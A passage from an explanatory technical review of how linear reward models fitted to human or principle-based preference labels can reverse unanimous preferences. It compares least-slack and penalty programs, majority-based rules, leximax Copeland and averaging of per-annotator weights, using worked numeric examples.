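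Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, made a related measurement using written principles in place of annotators. On pairs where the principles agreed, the human label contradicted them in 28.9% of cases in the HH safety data set and in 15 to 20% in PKU, another safety data set. Reward models trained on the human labels contradicted the principles at close to the human rate.

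These rates are far higher than 2.24%, but they measure a different failure. The reward models were trained on people's overall verdicts, not on the principles' votes, so they mostly reproduced disagreements already in their labels. A reversal in the sense used here requires the votes themselves to be unanimous. But for a developer who cares about the principles, contradictory labels may be the larger problem.

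### A small correction for each response

The two programs of Nasipuri and colleagues start from a reward with one extra term:

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d + ε(x).

Each response x has its own correction ε(x), called slack. With large enough corrections the reward can produce any ranking, so the least-slack program minimises the sum of |ε(x)| over all responses, while requiring that the preferred response in each pair lead by at least a fixed margin and that each weight lie between −1 and 1.

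Majority preferences can form cycles, which no reward can satisfy. To break them, Nasipuri and colleagues order the responses by how many majority votes each one loses, fewest first, and drop any majority preference that runs against this order. This never drops a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers a to b, then any response that beats a by majority also beats b. Since b also loses to a, a has fewer losses and comes before b.

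The corrected reward therefore respects every unanimous preference on any data, whether or not the annotators are linear. The total correction also shows how much the features contribute. With all weights at zero, four responses in a fixed order need a total correction of four margins (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5), or 0.02 over 500 topics. The least-slack program needed about 0.0021 with 768 features and 0.0126 with 150, so the linear part reduced the total correction by roughly 90% with 768 features and 37% with 150.

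A new response has no correction, however, so a developer has to drop the corrections and use the weights alone, which loses the guarantee. Nasipuri and colleagues show how badly this can turn out with four responses whose only feature has the values −3, −2, −1 and 60. A single annotator ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. The least-slack program picks a weight of about −0.016, which reverses four of her six preferences, while any positive weight reverses only two. It picks a negative weight because the response at 60 is so far away that even a tiny weight puts it well below −1 and −2, which saves more correction than the other pairs require. Distance therefore distorts this method too, even though it doesn't use the Bradley–Terry loss.

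The penalty program adds a penalty for every pair on which the linear part alone falls short of the margin. In this example, a large enough penalty makes the weight positive. Nasipuri and colleagues penalize the size of each shortfall because counting the reversed pairs exactly would require an integer program, which is slow to solve.

### Why counting majorities is not enough

Without the corrections, both programs can reverse a unanimous preference, whatever the penalty. Their constraints depend only on which response in each pair has the majority, and so does the rule the proof uses to break cycles. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only this information can produce such a reversal, even when all annotators are linear.

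Their proof uses nine responses, four features and five annotators. Response a has all four features equal to 0.2. Responses p₁ to p₄ each have one feature equal to 1 and the others equal to 0, and n₁ to n₄ are the same but with −1 in place of 1.

No linear reward ranks a first. The reward of a is a fifth of the sum of four weights, so it is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight responses scores exactly the largest absolute weight, so it ranks above a unless all weights are zero, in which case everything ties.

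Every annotator in the proof ranks one of the p responses first, then a, then the other p responses, and finally the n responses in reverse order. Weights like (1, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) produce this kind of ranking, so the annotators are linear. The table gives four groups of five annotators, where 2134 means that an annotator ranks p₂ first, then a, then p₁, p₃ and p₄.

| Response the rule puts above a | Rankings of the five annotators |
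|---|---|
| p₁ | 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123, 4123 |
| p₂ | 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241, 4123 |
| p₃ | 1234, 1234, 2341, 2341, 4123 |
| p₄ | 1234, 1234, 2413, 2413, 3412 |

All four groups have the same majority preference on every pair. In each row, for instance, p₁ beats p₂, p₄ beats p₁, and a beats everything. A rule that uses only majorities must therefore return the same reward for all four groups. But in each row, nobody ranks the listed response first, so everyone prefers a to it. If the rule puts any p response above a, one of the four groups unanimously disagrees, and if it puts an n response above a, all four do.

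The result matters in practice because, according to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting. An unrestricted reward fitted to these labels still respects unanimous preferences, because it ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority (the Copeland rule). If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and every response that b beats, so a ranks higher. With a linear reward, discarding the vote shares removes the information needed to protect unanimous pairs.

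Ge and colleagues did find one benefit of fitting a linear reward to majority labels. It returns the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can produce that ranking, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit does not always do.

They also tried the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the annotators' pairwise votes. When restricted to rankings that a linear reward can produce, it too can reverse a unanimous preference. The rule ignores distances, so distance cannot be the only cause of reversals. Sometimes every linear reward that ranks a above b disagrees with many votes on other pairs.

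### Filling the ranking from the top

Ge and colleagues recommend a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which builds a ranking one place at a time. For each place, it considers the remaining responses in order of how many others they beat by majority, starting with the most. It picks the first one for which some linear reward produces the ranking so far, puts that response next and respects every unanimous preference. A linear program checks whether such a reward exists for each candidate.

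In the table's second group, response a has eight majority wins, p₁ and p₂ have six each, and p₃ and p₄ have five each. The rule tests a for first place and rejects it because no linear reward can rank it first. It also rejects p₂, because everyone prefers a to p₂. Response p₁ passes and takes first place, and a then passes for second. Response p₂ comes third, followed by p₃ and p₄ in an order that depends on how the rule breaks ties. The mirror images follow in reverse order. The resulting ranking preserves every preference that all five annotators share.

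If the annotators are linear, the rule always produces a ranking, because each annotator's own ranking meets the unanimity condition. It also returns the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it. Nasipuri and colleagues' main objection is that the rule cannot fill even the first place if no linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences. They also point out that the number of linear programs can grow with the square of the number of responses, reaching about two million for 2,000 responses.

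Ge and colleagues present the rule with complete rankings but note that it needs only which option the majority prefers in each pair and a list of unanimous pairs, both of which a developer could estimate from a sample. Estimating the list this way is risky because ten annotators may all prefer a to b even when a tenth of the population does not, and a few mistaken entries could leave the rule unable to produce any ranking.

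The rule also doesn't guarantee that the reward will respect unanimous preferences between new responses, because it only chooses a ranking of the responses in the data, and many weight vectors produce the same ranking. In the four-response example with rounder numbers, b is at (0, 0), c at (1, 0), d at (0, 1) and a at (0.12, −0.10). Two annotators have weights (10, 11) and one has (−1, −3). The rule returns the majority's ranking, d, c, a, b. A developer might well end up with the weights (1, 1.15), which produce this ranking. If two new responses differ by (1.12, −1), the annotators score the difference at 0.2 and 1.88, so all three prefer the first response, but the reward scores it at −0.03 and so ranks the second response higher.

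### Averaging separately fitted weights

A simpler method, which also protects new pairs, fits a separate linear reward to each annotator's labels and averages the weights. As with the annotators' own weights, the averaged reward ranks a above b whenever everyone prefers a to b and each fitted reward agrees with its annotator on that pair. This holds even if a and b were not in the data and the annotators' preferences are not linear on other pairs.

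The annotators' fitted weight vectors need a common scale before they are averaged. A linear annotator's Bradley–Terry weights grow without bound during fitting, so an unscaled average would favour the annotator whose fit ran longest. Rescaling each vector to length one solves this, but it must be done after the fit, because fixing the length during the fit can itself cause a reversal.

In the four-response example, suppose each fit picks the direction that makes its annotator's smallest lead as large as possible. The two annotators who rank d first get weights of about (0.70, 0.71), and the third gets (−0.09, −1.00). The average over all three is about (0.44, 0.14), which gives these rewards:

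| Response | Pooled Bradley–Terry fit | Average of separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.819 | 0.144 |
| c | 0.584 | 0.438 |
| a | −0.012 | 0.038 |
| b | 0 | 0 |

Averaging fixes the reversal but puts c above d, although two of the three annotators prefer d. The third annotator dislikes the second feature strongly enough to outweigh the other two. Averaging therefore does not guarantee the majority's ranking. Its results on disputed pairs also depend on the units of the features, because the units affect each vector's length. Averaging ranks unanimous pairs correctly in any units, as long as the separate fits rank them correctly.

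That condition is hard to meet with human annotators. In a model with 768 features, twenty labelled pairs reveal very little about an annotator's preferences on most new pairs. A preference for medium length is a worse problem, because every annotator's fit makes the same mistake and averaging doesn't remove it. The method is better suited to written principles. As Hollender and Kraiczy note, it is cheap to have a model judge the same pair under many principles, and some developers already train separate objectives and combine them later. A developer who wants to keep a single pooled loss can instead balance the directions and lengths of the comparisons, though so far this is guaranteed to work only under idealised conditions.

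### Does anyone need a rule for unanimous pairs?

These rules protect pairs on which everyone agrees, and such pairs are very rare when there are many annotators. If each annotator independently prefers a to b with probability 0.9, all of them prefer a 59% of the time with five annotators, 12% of the time with twenty, and almost never with a hundred.

Hollender and Kraiczy reply by proposing a few written principles in place of a crowd. If pairs were ranked at random under each of three principles, all three rankings would agree on a quarter of the pairs, and principles such as honesty and helpfulness should agree more often than that. The reply works less well for a long list of principles, since ten random rankings would agree on only one pair in 512. It also shifts part of the problem to choosing the principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that a set of principles itself comes from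 combining people's preferences, so someone has already decided which views count.

Small groups of people can agree fairly often too. The five rankers in the deliberation data all agreed on about a quarter of pairs, four times the rate for random rankings. However, the statements they ranked were written to find common ground, so they may attract more agreement than most chatbot answers.

Halpern and colleagues defend the condition on the grounds that reversing a unanimous preference means ignoring the strongest possible signal of agreement. They don't claim that unanimity is common. Near-unanimous preferences can also be reversed, because the fitted weights change gradually. Suppose the three annotators in the four-response example are replaced with 300 in the same proportions, and one more is added with weights (1, 2), who prefers b to a. The pair is no longer unanimous, so no rule about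 unanimous pairs applies to it. But one annotator in 301 barely changes the weights, and the model still ranks b above a, even though the other 300 prefer a.
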